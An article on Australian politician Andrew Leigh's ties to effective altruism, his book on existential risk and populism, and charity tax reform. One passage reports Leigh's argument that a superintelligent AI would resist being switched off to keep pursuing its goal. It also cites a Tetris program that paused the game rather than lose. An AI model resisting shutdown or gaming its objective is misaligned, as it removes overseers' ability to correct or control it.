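# Andrew Leigh's engagement with effective altruism and longtermism

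## From evidence-based charity to effective altruism, 2010 to 2020

Andrew Leigh (born 1972) is an Australian economist and Labor politician who has held a Canberra seat in the federal parliament since 2010. Before that he was a professor of economics at the Australian National University (ANU). He has a doctorate from Harvard's Kennedy School, and his research was mostly about inequality. In opposition he was shadow assistant treasurer. When Labor took office in 2022 he became an assistant minister responsible for charities, and by the time of Walker's live interview *Inequality and Egalitarianism* (2025), his titles also covered competition, the Treasury and employment. He also writes books and hosts an interview podcast, and has long engaged with the effective altruism movement through both.

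Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Malaria and malnutrition are typical targets, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What's Effective Altruism?* (2023). Devpolicy's *Peter Singer's effective altruism* (2016) dates the start of the movement to a book on global poverty by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, which asked readers to pledge a share of their income, rising from 1% for the lowest earners to 5% at US$105,000 and more above that. About 19,000 people had taken the pledge by 2016.

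The usual way to choose between ways of helping is to compare their expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A programme certain to save one life has an expected value of one life. A programme with a one-in-ten chance of saving fifty lives has an expected value of five, so it is better on this measure.

The same arithmetic helped shift part of the movement's attention from present poverty to the far future. If a child's distance from the donor does not weaken the child's claim to help, it is hard to see why distance in time should. Future people may vastly outnumber those alive today, so even a small cut in the chance of human extinction can have enormous expected value. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. In *Effective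 Altruism*, a 2020 lecture to a Harvard class, the philosopher Will MacAskill called it his most important realisation in ten years of work on how to do good. He put it more strongly, saying that people who want to do the most good should focus on the very long run. Much longtermist work concerns existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. People who gave to the poor and people who worried about extinction had been mixing in the same circles since the late 2000s. They reasoned in similar ways but had different standards of proof, because researchers can run experiments on malaria nets but not on human extinction.

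Economists habitually apply a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a future benefit counts for less than the same benefit today. This practice conflicts with longtermism. At 5%, a benefit of $105 next year is worth $100 now, and over five centuries the reduction compounds to a factor of about 39 billion. In a later interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Leigh said that at a 5% rate, one life today outweighs eight billion lives in 500 years' time. He finds that absurd and rejects discounting for human lives.

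### The randomista

Leigh was probably first drawn to effective altruism by its method, and longtermism had little to do with it. His maiden speech to parliament in 2010 already contained much of what would later appeal to him in the movement. He said his research had taught him that "good intentions are not enough". He named as a role model the US senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who began by assuming that any given social policy would have no measurable effect. He promised to say more about randomised policy trials, whose power he had come to appreciate in seminars at Harvard. He also spoke of his grandfather Keith Leigh, a Methodist minister who died of hypothermia at 59 while running up a snow-covered Mount Wellington, in Hobart, to raise money for overseas aid.

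A randomised controlled trial assigns people by chance to receive a programme or go without it, then compares the two groups. Leigh explained the logic at a launch of his book *Randomistas*, in a speech reproduced on the blog Club Troppo (*Andrew Leigh's excellent speech launching Randomistas*, 2018). His example was testing whether sleep makes people happier. Asking good sleepers how they feel will not settle the question, because cheerful people may fall asleep more easily. Instead, you could toss a coin for each of the 100 people in a room, ask those who get heads to sleep an extra hour, and survey everyone the next night. Because the coin toss does not depend on temperament, a clear difference between the groups probably comes from the extra sleep.

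Before entering parliament, as an economist at ANU, Leigh wrote a chapter, *Evidence-based policy*, proposing a central fund from which Australian states and territories could pay for randomised trials. This early interest led to the Australian Centre for Evaluation once he was in government. The chapter opens with the multivitamin he took every morning. Social Science Space's *Andrew Leigh on Randomistas* (2018) recounts that he had since stopped taking it, having read that trials found no gain in lifespan. Leigh cheerfully accepts the label "randomista", which comes from the Nobel laureate Angus Deaton, who doubts that trials deserve their reputation as the gold standard of evidence.

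The example in the launch speech most relevant to charity is the shoe company TOMS. Blake Mycoskie founded it after seeing barefoot children with blisters and infections in villages outside Buenos Aires. The company promised to donate a pair of shoes for every pair it sold, and it has given away more than 60 million pairs. After six years, it let economists randomise the distribution of shoes across eighteen communities in El Salvador. Most of the children wore the new canvas loafers most of the time. Their health did not improve, because the loafers generally replaced older shoes. Their self-esteem did not rise either, and they became more likely to feel dependent on outsiders. TOMS accepted the findings, began giving away sports shoes in many cases, and looked into offering shoes as a reward for school attendance and performance.

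This example illustrates effective altruism almost perfectly, because the giver had a kind impulse and changed course when the evidence went against it. Leigh made a similar point about malaria nets, a favourite cause of the movement, in the Australian Treasury's *Address to National Press Club, Canberra* (2023). He said that randomised trials suggest people are no more likely to use a net they paid for, even though it sounds sensible that they would be.

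Leigh also doesn't mention that most of the children in the shoe trial already had shoes, so its results are little guide to how new shoes would affect barefoot children like those who moved Mycoskie. Club Troppo's blogger admired the speech but worried about this kind of problem, that governments would build whole systems on trial results without much care for whether each result applied in other settings. A reader, Bruce Bradbury, raised a statistical problem with another of Leigh's examples, a Melbourne programme that gave 40 long-term homeless people three years of intensive support. They did better than the 40 people in the control group on housing and physical pain, but no better on drug use or mental health, and two people in each group ended up with a job. Bradbury pointed out that a trial with groups that small can detect only large effects, and that a small rise in the chance of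 getting someone off drugs might still be worth paying for.

Bruce Wydick, in *Review of Randomistas*, enjoyed the book and called Leigh a "true believer". Wydick had led the TOMS trial and did not oppose experiments, but he counted just two sentences on Deaton's critique and judged the book more a celebration of trials than an impartial reflection on them. Leigh took up the argument in person in February 2020, when he joined Lant Pritchett, a prominent critic of trials in development, on a panel titled *Debating RCTs, and other topics in impact evaluation* at an aid conference in Canberra. He had also conceded, in his 2018 podcast interview about the book, that a randomised trial is probably not the best way to work out what effect denuclearisation would have on the Korean peninsula, a concession that became more important once he began to write about catastrophe.

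### Rob Wiblin on *The Good Life*

On his podcast, *The Good Life*, Leigh seeks guests who can teach listeners about living "a happier, healthier and more ethical life", and for much of its run he introduced it as free of politics. On 14 March 2019 he released a 68-minute conversation with Rob Wiblin, which the episode list describes as being about "effective altruism and making the most of your 80,000 hours". Wiblin's employer, 80,000 Hours, advises people on how to do good with their careers and is named after the approximate number of hours in a working life. Wiblin had studied genetics and economics at ANU and worked as an economist in Australian government agencies before he ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to Giving What We Can's *Rob Wiblin*, so his background was similar to Leigh's.

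Leigh asked Wiblin what advice he would give his teenage self, which person had most shaped his view of an ethical life, how he approached giving to the homeless, and what he did to maximise his own happiness. These questions come from the summary in 80,000 Hours' *Rob Wiblin on human nature, new technology, and living a happy, healthy & ethical life*, which omits the answers and so doesn't show where Leigh agreed or disagreed. The question about the homeless is especially pointed for an effective altruist, because someone asking for money in the street is near and visible, while the movement's calculations usually favour people far away. 80,000 Hours released the episode together with Wiblin's interview with another host, Chad Grills, which concentrated on new technologies and existential risks. Leigh's interview dealt with more personal matters than Wiblin usually discussed. In early 2019,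 then, Leigh seems to have approached effective altruism mainly as a guide to personal conduct.

### The 2020 talk on social capital

On 21 November 2020 EA Global (2020), the movement's conference series, posted a video of Leigh titled *Why effective altruism is central to rebuilding social capital and egalitarianism*. He almost certainly gave the talk at EAGxAsia-Pacific, a virtual conference that opened that day. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EAGxAsia-Pacific 2020* (2020), local organisers created the conference when the pandemic ruled out separate meetings in Australia and Singapore. The Australian meeting had been due to take place at ANU, Leigh's old university. EA Global posted his talk in the same minute, and in the same playlist, as Lewis Bollard's talk on farm animals in the Asia-Pacific. It never produced a transcript, but the published abstract sets out his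 argument in four steps.

First, people in many advanced nations have become disconnected. They have fewer friends, join fewer organisations, and are less likely to belong to a political party, a church or a union. Leigh had worked at Harvard under Robert Putnam, the political scientist who wrote *Bowling Alone*, and two months before the talk he had launched *Reconnected* (2020), a book on the same theme that he wrote with Terrell. When people lose these ties, they lose social capital, the usual name for the networks and trust that let them cooperate. Leigh calls it "an ugly term for a beautiful concept" in Seriously Social's podcast episode *The reconnection revolution*. The episode reports that Australians probably know half as many neighbours as they did in the mid-1980s.

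Second, inequality is rising. In the 2010 speech, Leigh had warned that too much of it leaves people "occupying different suburbs, using different services". He told the Evatt Foundation that a growing body of research links the gap between rich and poor to the strength of the social fabric. This link is a correlation, and Leigh, who wrote *Randomistas*, would normally ask for stronger evidence.

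Third, effective altruism can raise both the quality and quantity of philanthropy by requiring rigorous evidence of impact. Fourth, more and better giving helps replace "individualism and isolation with collectivism and cooperation".

The claim about quality is the strongest part. Stefan Schubert observes in *Effective altruism and the human mind* that nobody would knowingly pay $100,000 for a smartphone available at $1,000, yet donors rarely compare charities on value. A movement that persuades them to do so could do a lot of good with the money they already give.

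Quantity is more doubtful, and the evidence for that doubt comes from Leigh's own book. Matthew Reisz retells the case in *A vote of confidence in the scientific method* (2018). The charity Freedom from Hunger sent out fundraising letters about a poor Peruvian widow called Rita. Half the recipients read that women like Rita were ready to end hunger in their families and communities. The other half read that the charity worked with independent researchers on rigorous studies of its programmes. Mentioning the research raised donation rates among larger donors but reduced generosity among small ones. The researchers' explanation was that small donors wanted a warm glow, and mentioning evaluation reminded them that aid can fail. The total sum might still go up, but if the aim is to rebuild civic life, the number of people taking part matters at least as much, and this evidence suggests that an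 appeal to rigour could reduce that number.

The step from giving to community is even weaker. A Canberra donor who gives to a malaria charity because of the evidence helps a family in another country without meeting any neighbours. Zoe Colvin had made a ruder version of this point seven years earlier in *Affective altruism* (2013), published in the Australian magazine *Overland*. She wrote that Singer's movement was "just about doing stuff with money", a way for comfortable Westerners to buy absolution by direct debit without treating anyone around them better. Her objection fails against effective altruism in general, since a net stops mosquitoes whatever the donor's motives, but it works against Leigh's talk because he chose to defend the movement by its effect on social ties.

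Leigh's view has some support. Effective altruism is itself something people join, with local groups, volunteers and conferences like the one he was addressing, and a public pledge to give is a social act. Its methods could also help Australians find out which neighbourhood projects work, which is close to the purpose of *Reconnected*. But the title would have been easier to defend if it had said "compatible with" instead of "central to". The local groups bring together people who already share an unusual outlook, and an impartial donor has no special reason to pay for a community garden in Canberra when a clinic abroad does more good per dollar. There is a similar problem with egalitarianism, since money sent to the world's poorest people narrows the gap between them and Australians but does little about the gap between one Australian suburb and another.

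The case concerned giving and civic life and did not rest on the far future, although MacAskill was by then presenting longtermism as the movement's great discovery. Leigh told Carroll that in about grade four he and a schoolmate agreed that nuclear war would come before they finished high school. But when he entered politics in 2010 he was, by his own account, "not largely concerned with catastrophic risk". He had climate change in mind, but not artificial intelligence. He said he changed his mind when he began to think in probabilities about what could end the human project, and in 2021 he published a book on the subject.

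## The 2021 book on existential risk and populism

MIT Press published Leigh's *What's the Worst That Could Happen?* on 9 November 2021. He wrote it during the Covid-19 pandemic and told an interviewer, as Global Geneva reported, that it had ironically taken a pandemic to make him think about the long term. After an opening chapter on why the future matters, he covers pandemics and bioterrorism, climate change, nuclear war and artificial intelligence, and then compares the odds.

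Most of this was familiar to people who worked on existential risk. The second half, on populism, was new. Leigh defines populism as politics, on the left or the right, that sets a pure people against a corrupt elite. He thinks it makes all the other dangers worse.

### Future lives at full value

Leigh's first premise is that a life in the distant future is worth as much as a life today. At the 5% discount rate he objects to, 8 billion lives in 500 years' time are worth about a fifth of one life now. Leigh also applies the same rate to the past. Over about 467 years, it reduces the value of a life by a factor of 8 billion. Christopher Columbus died in 1506, so by the same reasoning his life was worth more than the lives of everyone alive today combined.

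A rate of 5% is steep for such a long period. At 1%, the factor over 500 years is only about 145. That result is less absurd, but it doesn't answer the objection, because one person today would still outweigh a hundred people then. The usual reasons for discounting money are that a dollar can earn interest and that people in the future will probably be richer and need it less, but neither makes a life worth less. Leigh told Carroll that he shared MacAskill's view of valuing future lives less, which MacAskill calls "presentism" and likens to racism and sexism.

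Carroll wanted to agree but pointed out how little anyone knows about what will help people centuries from now. A problem that looks grave today might be easy to fix in ten years. Leigh accepted this as a reason to choose different actions, but not as a reason to give future people less weight. He was right to separate these questions, although much of the doubt about longtermism concerns whether anyone can predictably help. His argument is easiest to make for extinction, because nobody would be left to fix the mistake.

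There is a bigger gap between valuing future people equally and wanting there to be more of them. In *What's the worst that could happen?*, an article for the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, Leigh wrote that extinction would be tragic for those who never got to live as well as for those who died. There have been about 10,000 human generations so far, and he estimated that the sun will last long enough for another 30 million. But on a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone in particular, and a person who never exists loses nothing. Someone could hold that view and still reject discounting. Leigh's argument depends on the total view, on which additional happy lives count as a gain, and in 2021 he more or less assumed it. He returned to the question of future people in his 2026 lecture.

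When Carroll asked for a reason that did not depend on adding up utility, Leigh said that people who love their children will love their grandchildren, and he saw no reason for that love to stop at the descendants they will meet. He admitted that this argument would probably appeal less to people without children.

### One chance in six

Leigh takes his estimate of existential risk from Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Oxford, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six in *The Precipice* (2020). Leigh compared this to a 90-year-old's chance of dying within a year. He told Carroll that thinking through this number had convinced him the subject was getting far too little attention.

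Leigh describes existential risk as a game of Russian roulette that humanity plays once a century, with a one-in-six chance of losing each round. The chance of surviving ten rounds is (5/6)^10, or about 16%, so the chance of losing at some point in a millennium is about 84%, which he gives as five in six.

Ord's one-in-six estimate covers extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent dystopia. People would survive in the last two. In the Lowy article, Leigh presented the estimate as the chance of a "species-ending event". He was still using it this way in his 2026 lecture, where he defined extinction as the complete loss of the species (Australian Treasury, 2026). On Ord's reasoning, the chance of extinction must be lower than one in six.

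Gareth Evans, a former Labor foreign minister, thought Leigh should have explained the risk estimates better. In *Meeting the challenge of Global Extinction* (Australian Book Review, 2022), he called the individual estimates "knowledgeable guesstimates" and said that uninitiated readers would not see how they combined into a total risk of one in six.

Ord puts the chance of catastrophe from AI at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in thirty, and from nuclear war and climate change at one in a thousand each. If the four risks are independent, the chance of escaping them all is 0.9 × 0.967 × 0.999 × 0.999, or about 87%, which leaves a 13% chance of catastrophe. Ord's total is higher, at one in six, mainly because he includes other man-made dangers, some of which nobody has foreseen. Most of the total comes from AI. If the AI estimate were one in a hundred, the four risks together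 would come to less than 5%.

The sources of the individual estimates are less clear. When Carroll pressed him on nuclear war, Leigh conceded that the numbers were "heavily back of the envelope", with huge margins of error. He said he was after orders of magnitude, and his point was that the risk is "bigger than you'd think". This is a decent reply to Evans. If Ord's figure is five times too high, the true risk is still one in thirty, and few people would board a plane with those odds. But Leigh, who also wrote *Randomistas*, was basing a book on expert judgement, which he would not have accepted as evidence for a job-training scheme.

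The five-in-six figure needs more caution because it assumes that the risk stays the same for ten centuries. Leigh did say "if", but the assumption also weakens his case for the far future. A species with a one-in-six chance of destruction every century would last only about five more centuries on average, so preventing a catastrophe now would save hundreds of years of human life, not 30 million generations. The larger number requires the risk to fall and stay low. Leigh wants policies that would lower it, so his millennium figure is best read as a warning about what happens if nobody acts.

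Leigh hesitated most over including climate change, but the work of the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman persuaded him. He told Carroll that Weitzman put the odds of a six-degree rise at perhaps one in ten and of a ten-degree rise at one in a hundred. He then brought up Venus, which lost its water to a runaway greenhouse effect and now has a surface temperature of about 460 degrees. Carroll replied that ten degrees is very different from a few hundred. Leigh agreed that the Venus scenario was very improbable, and he had already accepted that a worse life for future generations differs from having no future generations. Weitzman's estimates are a strong reason to cut emissions, but they don't show that a ten-degree rise would end the species.

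AI accounts for more than half of Ord's total, and Leigh also ranked it as the most worrying risk. He feared that a superintelligent machine would have values unrelated to human ones and would do damage while pursuing some harmless-sounding goal. Carroll asked why nobody could just unplug it. Leigh answered with the example of a program that researchers had set to play Tetris, a game that nobody can win. The program paused the game just before the last brick landed. Carroll suspected that people were projecting animals' evolved survival instinct onto machines, which need not have one. Leigh replied that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, because it cannot pursue the goal otherwise. That argument is better than his Tetris example, in which the program found a loophole in its scoring and did not need to understand what being switched off meant.

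### Fifteen times likelier than a car crash

On 17 January 2022, Leigh discussed the book with Julian Huppert at an event hosted by Jesus College, Cambridge, and the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to his podcast notes, *Discussing 'What's the Worst That Could Happen?' at Cambridge University* (Leigh, 2022). Jesus College's *What's the worst that could happen?* introduces the online talk with the claim that readers are more likely to die from a catastrophe than in a car crash.

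The publisher's description of the 2024 paperback of Leigh's *What's the Worst That Could Happen?* says that a catastrophe is fifteen times more likely than a fatal car crash to kill "a typical US resident", and thirty-one times more likely than murder. The Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia, on its page for the 2021 book, gives the same figure of fifteen, but for "the typical Australian".

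They can't both be right, because American roads are much more dangerous than Australian ones. *International road safety comparisons 2019* (2021), from the Australian government's transport research bureau, BITRE, gives 10.99 road deaths per 100,000 people in the United States and 4.68 in Australia. By comparison, a one-in-six chance over a century works out at about 167 deaths per 100,000 people a year.

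| Country | Road deaths per 100,000 people, 2019 | Catastrophe risk as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 10.99 | about 15 |
| Australia | 4.68 | about 36 |

The claim is therefore based on American road deaths. For Australians, Ord's odds imply a figure more than double the fifteen Leigh gives, so the mistake understates his case.

The calculation is also relevant to a complaint about the book's chapter on probability, which compares the odds of catastrophe over a century with the reader's odds of dying from various causes in the next year. Without a conversion, that would make catastrophe look about a hundred times more likely than it should. The fifteen-times figure avoids this error, since the arithmetic works only if both risks cover the same length of time.

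Another problem is that the calculation spreads Ord's odds evenly over a hundred years. That is reasonable for asteroids, but for AI, one in ten over a century would mean a one-in-a-thousand chance that it killed everyone in 2022, and nobody thought that year's systems could do it. The danger rises as AI improves, and might fall again if people learn to control it. Leigh's comparison works better over the lifetime of a young reader, who will live through most of the century, than for next year.

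### Insurance for the species

Leigh argues for spending money on prevention by comparing it to home insurance. He told The Canberra Times that probably none of these risks would end the world, but that they deserved a little more energy, just as people insure their homes against disasters they don't expect. In the interview that Global Geneva reported, he complained that politicians spend their time on problems the size of a lost mobile phone when they should be asking whether the house will burn down.

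The insurance analogy conveys that an unlikely danger can still be worth paying to avoid. Leigh's recommendations are closer to a smoke alarm, though, because insurance pays out after a loss and an extinction would leave nobody to pay. The analogy doesn't depend on longtermism. Among 8 billion people, a one-in-six chance of extinction over a century amounts to about 13 million expected deaths a year. On those odds, someone who cared only about people now alive could support most of his programme.

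Leigh used effective altruist reasoning when he told Carroll that governments put their money in the wrong places. He had learned from GiveWell, which evaluates charities, that the best charities can be a hundred or a thousand times as effective as the worst, and he saw similar gaps between catastrophic risks. He put the odds of a catastrophic asteroid impact in the next century at about one in a million, and of a bioterrorist attack that wiped out humanity at one in thirty. Yet governments had responded fairly well to asteroids, while the budget for monitoring the Biological Weapons Convention was smaller than that of a typical McDonald's restaurant. ProMED, a service that collates doctors' reports of new diseases and gave early notice of Covid-19, ran on a million dollars a year. Some large risks are hard to reduce, so the size of a risk doesn't by itself show where the next dollar will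 do most good. But these sums were so small that it would be surprising if more money didn't help.

Leigh described how researchers at the University of Alberta ordered pieces of DNA online and assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in about six months for around $100,000. The journal *Science* rejected their paper because others might misuse the research, but another journal published it. As a cheap measure that might help, Leigh supported a proposal by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to make DNA-printing machines check every order against a list of dangerous sequences. He was much less keen on Elon Musk's idea of settling other planets as a backup for humanity. Calling himself "a cost-benefit guy", he said it would cost far more than getting rival AI teams to coordinate.

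Carroll asked whether Leigh's colleagues in parliament rolled their eyes at all this. Leigh answered that politicians had taken up individual risks at different times, but few had taken on the idea of catastrophic risk as a whole. He said nuclear war had frightened everyone in the 1980s, and politicians were now focused on pandemics and climate change, but many still thought of runaway AI as science fiction. Carroll also asked whether parliament was considering any bills on publishing dangerous biology, and Leigh said there were only proposals.

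When Carroll wondered how any of this would win votes, Leigh gave the example of asteroids. He said that NASA responded immediately to two 1998 disaster films by setting up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office. That office dates from 2016, though NASA did open one in 1998 to track objects near Earth. Leigh admitted that asteroids were probably an exception, since Hollywood has made plenty of films about pandemics and nuclear war without much effect on policy.

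### Populism as a risk factor

Leigh blames the neglect partly on short-sighted voters and politicians, and partly on populists, who make them more short-sighted. Someone in a bar fight, he says, is unlikely to be thinking about a retirement fund. He argues that long-term threats call for strong science, effective institutions, global engagement and a sense of cooperation, and that populists are "anti-intellectual, anti-institutional, anti-international and anti-irenic", the last meaning opposed to peace and consensus. By his count, the number of populist leaders in office had quintupled since 1990.

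Leigh's best evidence comes from Donald Trump, who as president withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris climate agreement. In 2018 the leaders of Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change, but Trump's administration declined to support it. These cases support the claim that populists damage international cooperation, but the wider claim is less secure. Leigh thought Covid-19 vaccine development had gone remarkably well, and the American programme that paid for much of it began under Trump. He also counts Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as populists, but both appealed to scientists when campaigning for stronger action on climate change, so the four "antis" describe the populist right much better than the populist left.

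Christopher Coyne, an economist at George Mason University, objected that Leigh blamed the wrong culprit. In a review on the Independent Institute's website, he pointed out that nuclear weapons exist because governments built them, and that powers governments take in an emergency tend to outlast it. Efforts to prevent catastrophe might cause the loss of democracy that Leigh fears. This is a serious objection to emergency rule, but it has less force against Leigh's actual proposals. Taking missiles off hair-trigger alert limits what a government can do quickly, and screening DNA orders needs no emergency powers. Coyne also credited the mass movement against nuclear weapons with restraining governments. The movement shows that citizens matter, but they had to work by pressuring the states that owned the bombs.

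Leigh differs most clearly from Ord on totalitarianism. He told Carroll that he would add to Ord's list "widespread authoritarianism enabled by surveillance technologies", and he devotes a chapter to the subject, with Hitler, Hugo Chávez and Ferdinand Marcos as examples of leaders who won elections and then dismantled democracy. Ord worries about a permanent global dystopia, whereas Leigh's examples are terrible national regimes, two of which fell within a few decades. Nationalists who despise international institutions also seem unlikely to build a world government. The best argument for Leigh's ranking is that new surveillance tools might make such regimes much harder to overthrow. Still, his case that populism raises other risks is more convincing than his case that it could lead to permanent tyranny.

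### Weekend voting and Stoic calm

For the individual risks, Leigh recommends measures that specialists already favoured, such as a promise by nuclear states not to strike first. To counter populism, he proposes democratic reforms, especially in the United States. He would hold elections on weekends, stop politicians from drawing electoral boundaries, let voters rank candidates and reform the electoral college. His most radical suggestion is compulsory voting, which Australia enforces with a fine that he put at less than an hour's average wage.

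Leigh's former ANU colleague Paul 't Hart admired the book's diagnosis but found its cure "humdrum". His *Welcome to the Titanic* (2021) compared the book to Al Gore's *An Inconvenient Truth*, which followed 200 frightening pages on the climate with advice about light bulbs and thermostats. He contrasted Leigh with Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli policy scholar who wants a global directorate of specially trained rulers with the military power to enforce its decisions. Dror's plan matches the size of the threat, but it would create the kind of unaccountable world power that Leigh counts among the threats. A remedy also doesn't have to be as dramatic as the danger. 't Hart's criticism is strongest on the narrower point that weekend voting has no clear connection to engineered viruses.

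Evans pointed out, more awkwardly for Leigh, that Australia has had most of these reforms for decades. He accepted that they might have spared the country some of populism's worst excesses, but he saw no sign that they had produced far-sighted government. Leigh himself told The Canberra Times that One Nation and the United Australia Party were undermining health policy during the pandemic. The best defence is that neither party was close to governing, and Leigh's argument requires only that the reforms keep populists out of office. But one country's experience is weak evidence that they do, and this defence does not answer Leigh's own complaint about short-term politics in Australia, the country he knows best.

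In the book, Leigh traces the rise of populism to five causes, which he calls jobs, snobs, race, pace and luck. They stand for insecure work, party elites who don't take the threat seriously, racial fear, rapid change and close elections that could have gone the other way. Changing the voting rules does little about the first four. Coyne raised a related problem, asking what happens if people vote on a weekend, as the law requires, and choose a populist. Outside the book, Leigh suggested remedies that do address the causes he named, though only in a few lines. In the Lowy Institute article he called for well-paid jobs in communities hit by technological change and for an education system open to everyone. He also told Carroll that populist anger drew on the loss of manufacturing work.

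Leigh's last recommendation is a personal one, to counter angry politics with courage, prudence, justice and moderation, the four virtues of the ancient Stoics, who prized self-control. The economist Joshua Gans, who had written a more cheerful book with Leigh in 2019, was unconvinced. In *How bad can it all be*, Gans wrote that some of these dangers called for a degree of panic. He also doubted that they would wipe out all of humanity, and noted that they had all arisen under democracy. Leigh could answer that calm people can still act fast, and that a nuclear crisis is a poor time for panic. But when Carroll asked how to make people more Stoic, Leigh said he had no good strategy, though he tried not to attack people ruthlessly himself.

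## Effective altruism and charity policy in government, 2022 to 2026

Six weeks before the May 2022 federal election, Leigh announced in Melbourne that a Labor government would aim to double philanthropy by 2030. In the speech, he told the stories of his grandfather Keith and of Alfred Nobel, whose obituary appeared while he was still alive. Leigh had addressed an effective altruism conference in 2020. After Labor won the election, he became the minister responsible for charities, including those run by the effective altruism movement.

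By 2026, productivity had replaced employment in Leigh's titles, according to the National Press Club's *The Hon. Dr Andrew Leigh MP* (2026). An assistant minister can argue for changing the rules to widen tax deductions, but these cost money and the treasurer controls the budget.

### On stage and on the podcast

Leigh kept up his ties with effective altruism in office, joining the keynote panel at the movement's Australian conference in 2023. EAGxAustralia released the panel as *Effective policy in Australia* (2024). The other speakers all worked on causes that effective altruists favour. Bidda Jones leads strategy at the Australian Alliance for Animals, and Marianne Hanson researches arms control and disarmament at the University of Queensland. Greg Sadler runs Good Ancestors Policy, which presses governments to act on catastrophic risks such as pandemics and unsafe AI. He was also secretary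 of Effective Altruism Australia, a charity that raises money for the movement's preferred causes.

Sadler's group had helped write a submission asking for changes to charity tax law, and a government inquiry was still under way. The published description of the 92-minute session covers only the speakers' careers and does not show whether Leigh made or refused any promise. His presence gave the organisers access to a minister and some respectability, but it did not amount to a policy.

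On 3 June 2026, Leigh released a 45-minute interview on *The Good Life* with Grace Adams, the chief executive of Effective Altruism Australia. In the episode note, he directs listeners to the charity's appeal for the end of the financial year, when many Australians make tax-deductible donations. Leigh, the minister for charities, had promoted other charities in much the same way. In notes for earlier episodes, he asks for donations to the Blue Dragon Children's Foundation and for volunteers at Orange Sky, which washes clothes for homeless people.

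The note doesn't mention the movement's worst scandal, the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's biggest donors and later went to prison for fraud. It is hard to find any public comment by Leigh on the collapse, or any criticism by him of the movement as a whole. That is weak evidence of his views, since he may never have been asked.

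### What effective altruists wanted

Australian donors can deduct a gift from their taxable income only if the charity has "deductible gift recipient" status. To get it, a charity must usually fit one of about fifty categories in the tax law, and fewer than half of registered charities have it. Private giving funds, which hold around $11 billion, can give only to charities with this status. These figures come from Inflection Points' *Fixing Australian Philanthropy*, a recording of a Melbourne event, apparently from early 2026, at which Adams and others argued for reform.

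Donations to Effective Altruism Australia are tax-deductible because it relieves poverty, and from 2017 to 2023 it granted almost $20 million for bed nets and similar programmes. It had difficulty with the movement's other causes. In its submission to the Productivity Commission, the government's independent advisory body, it asked for three main changes.

One change the charity sought was deductible status for charities that work on catastrophic risk and for more animal charities. Under the law's defence category, a charity could qualify by looking after members of the armed forces or maintaining war memorials, but not by trying to prevent a nuclear war. The submission included a short amendment that would add the reduction of "extreme, catastrophic or existential risks" to the category. The charity proposed as a test case the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), founded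 in Melbourne, which had won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize and still lacked deductible status. The charity argued that a new law would be a bad one if ICAN could not qualify under it. The existing law also favoured charities that care for injured or mistreated animals over those that try to stop the mistreatment.

The charity also wanted permission to pursue several purposes at once. It had had to set up a separate environmental charity to raise money for climate work, and Adams told the Melbourne event that fewer than four full-time staff were running two legal entities with two audits. The charity also employed two people to bring supporters together, but was unsure whether they could legally organise a meeting about pandemics or nuclear war. The charity's concern was close to Leigh's 2020 argument that effective altruism could help rebuild social ties, and gave that argument a practical example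 it had lacked.

The boldest request was for a government body to evaluate charities by their impact, as GiveWell does. The government had partly invited this by asking the Commission, in its terms of reference, to examine how well donors could use evidence to compare charities, and to consider "overseas impact evaluation comparison sites". Leigh had cited GiveWell when explaining to Carroll how much charities differ. It isn't clear who wrote the clause on comparison sites, but it came before the submission and is the most recognisably effective altruist idea in the government's charity policy.

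An official evaluator could be misused, though, because charities often criticise governments, and a government could punish them with poor ratings. In his *Address to the National Press Club, Canberra* (2026), Leigh accused the previous government of waging a "war on charities" and pressing them to keep quiet. A future government with the same aim would find official ratings useful. The Productivity Commission also seems to have had doubts. Good Ancestors Policy's *Productivity Commission Inquiry into Philanthropy* says that the draft report was sceptical about one method of raising the sector's impact, and that the group responded with "more practical ways" to evaluate charities.

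### What the government did

The Productivity Commission's *Future foundations for giving* (2024) found that the rules on which charities can receive tax-deductible donations had "no coherent policy rationale" and recommended replacing the eligible categories with three principles. An activity should benefit the community and be undersupplied without help, tax-deductible giving should be a good way to support it, and donors should be unlikely to turn their gifts into private benefits. Between 5,000 and 15,000 more charities would have deductible status, including more animal charities and many that campaign for policy changes. Charities with several eligible purposes would need only one endorsement. The Commission estimated the net cost at about $70 million a year, with a lot of uncertainty.

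Good Ancestors Policy wrote that the draft had "accepted many of our arguments". The draft did agree with many of them, but this is weak evidence of influence, because the Commission had already recommended gradually widening deductible status in 2010, a government working group had gone further in 2013, and this inquiry received 1,611 public submissions. Effective altruists joined a long-standing campaign and added catastrophic risk to its list of causes.

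The government then moved slowly. When it released the report, it promised to consider the recommendations but immediately set aside the one to withdraw deductible status from school building funds (Treasury Ministers, *Productivity Commission final report on philanthropic giving*, 2024). In 2024, seven years after ICAN won its Nobel prize, Parliament gave it deductible status by naming it in the law. The Commission had criticised that route as slow and opaque, and naming one charity does not help others with the same problem.

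A week after the Adams interview came out, David Crosbie of the Community Council for Australia asked Leigh what had happened to the main recommendation. Leigh's answer appears in the Treasury Ministers' *National Press Club address Q&A, Canberra* (2026). He agreed that nobody starting from scratch would design the system this way, and said reform would bring in public media and animal welfare charities. But he said reform carried "a significant fiscal tag", and with the budget in deficit the government would first have to find savings. He didn't mention catastrophic risk, the subject of his book and of a lecture he had given three weeks earlier.

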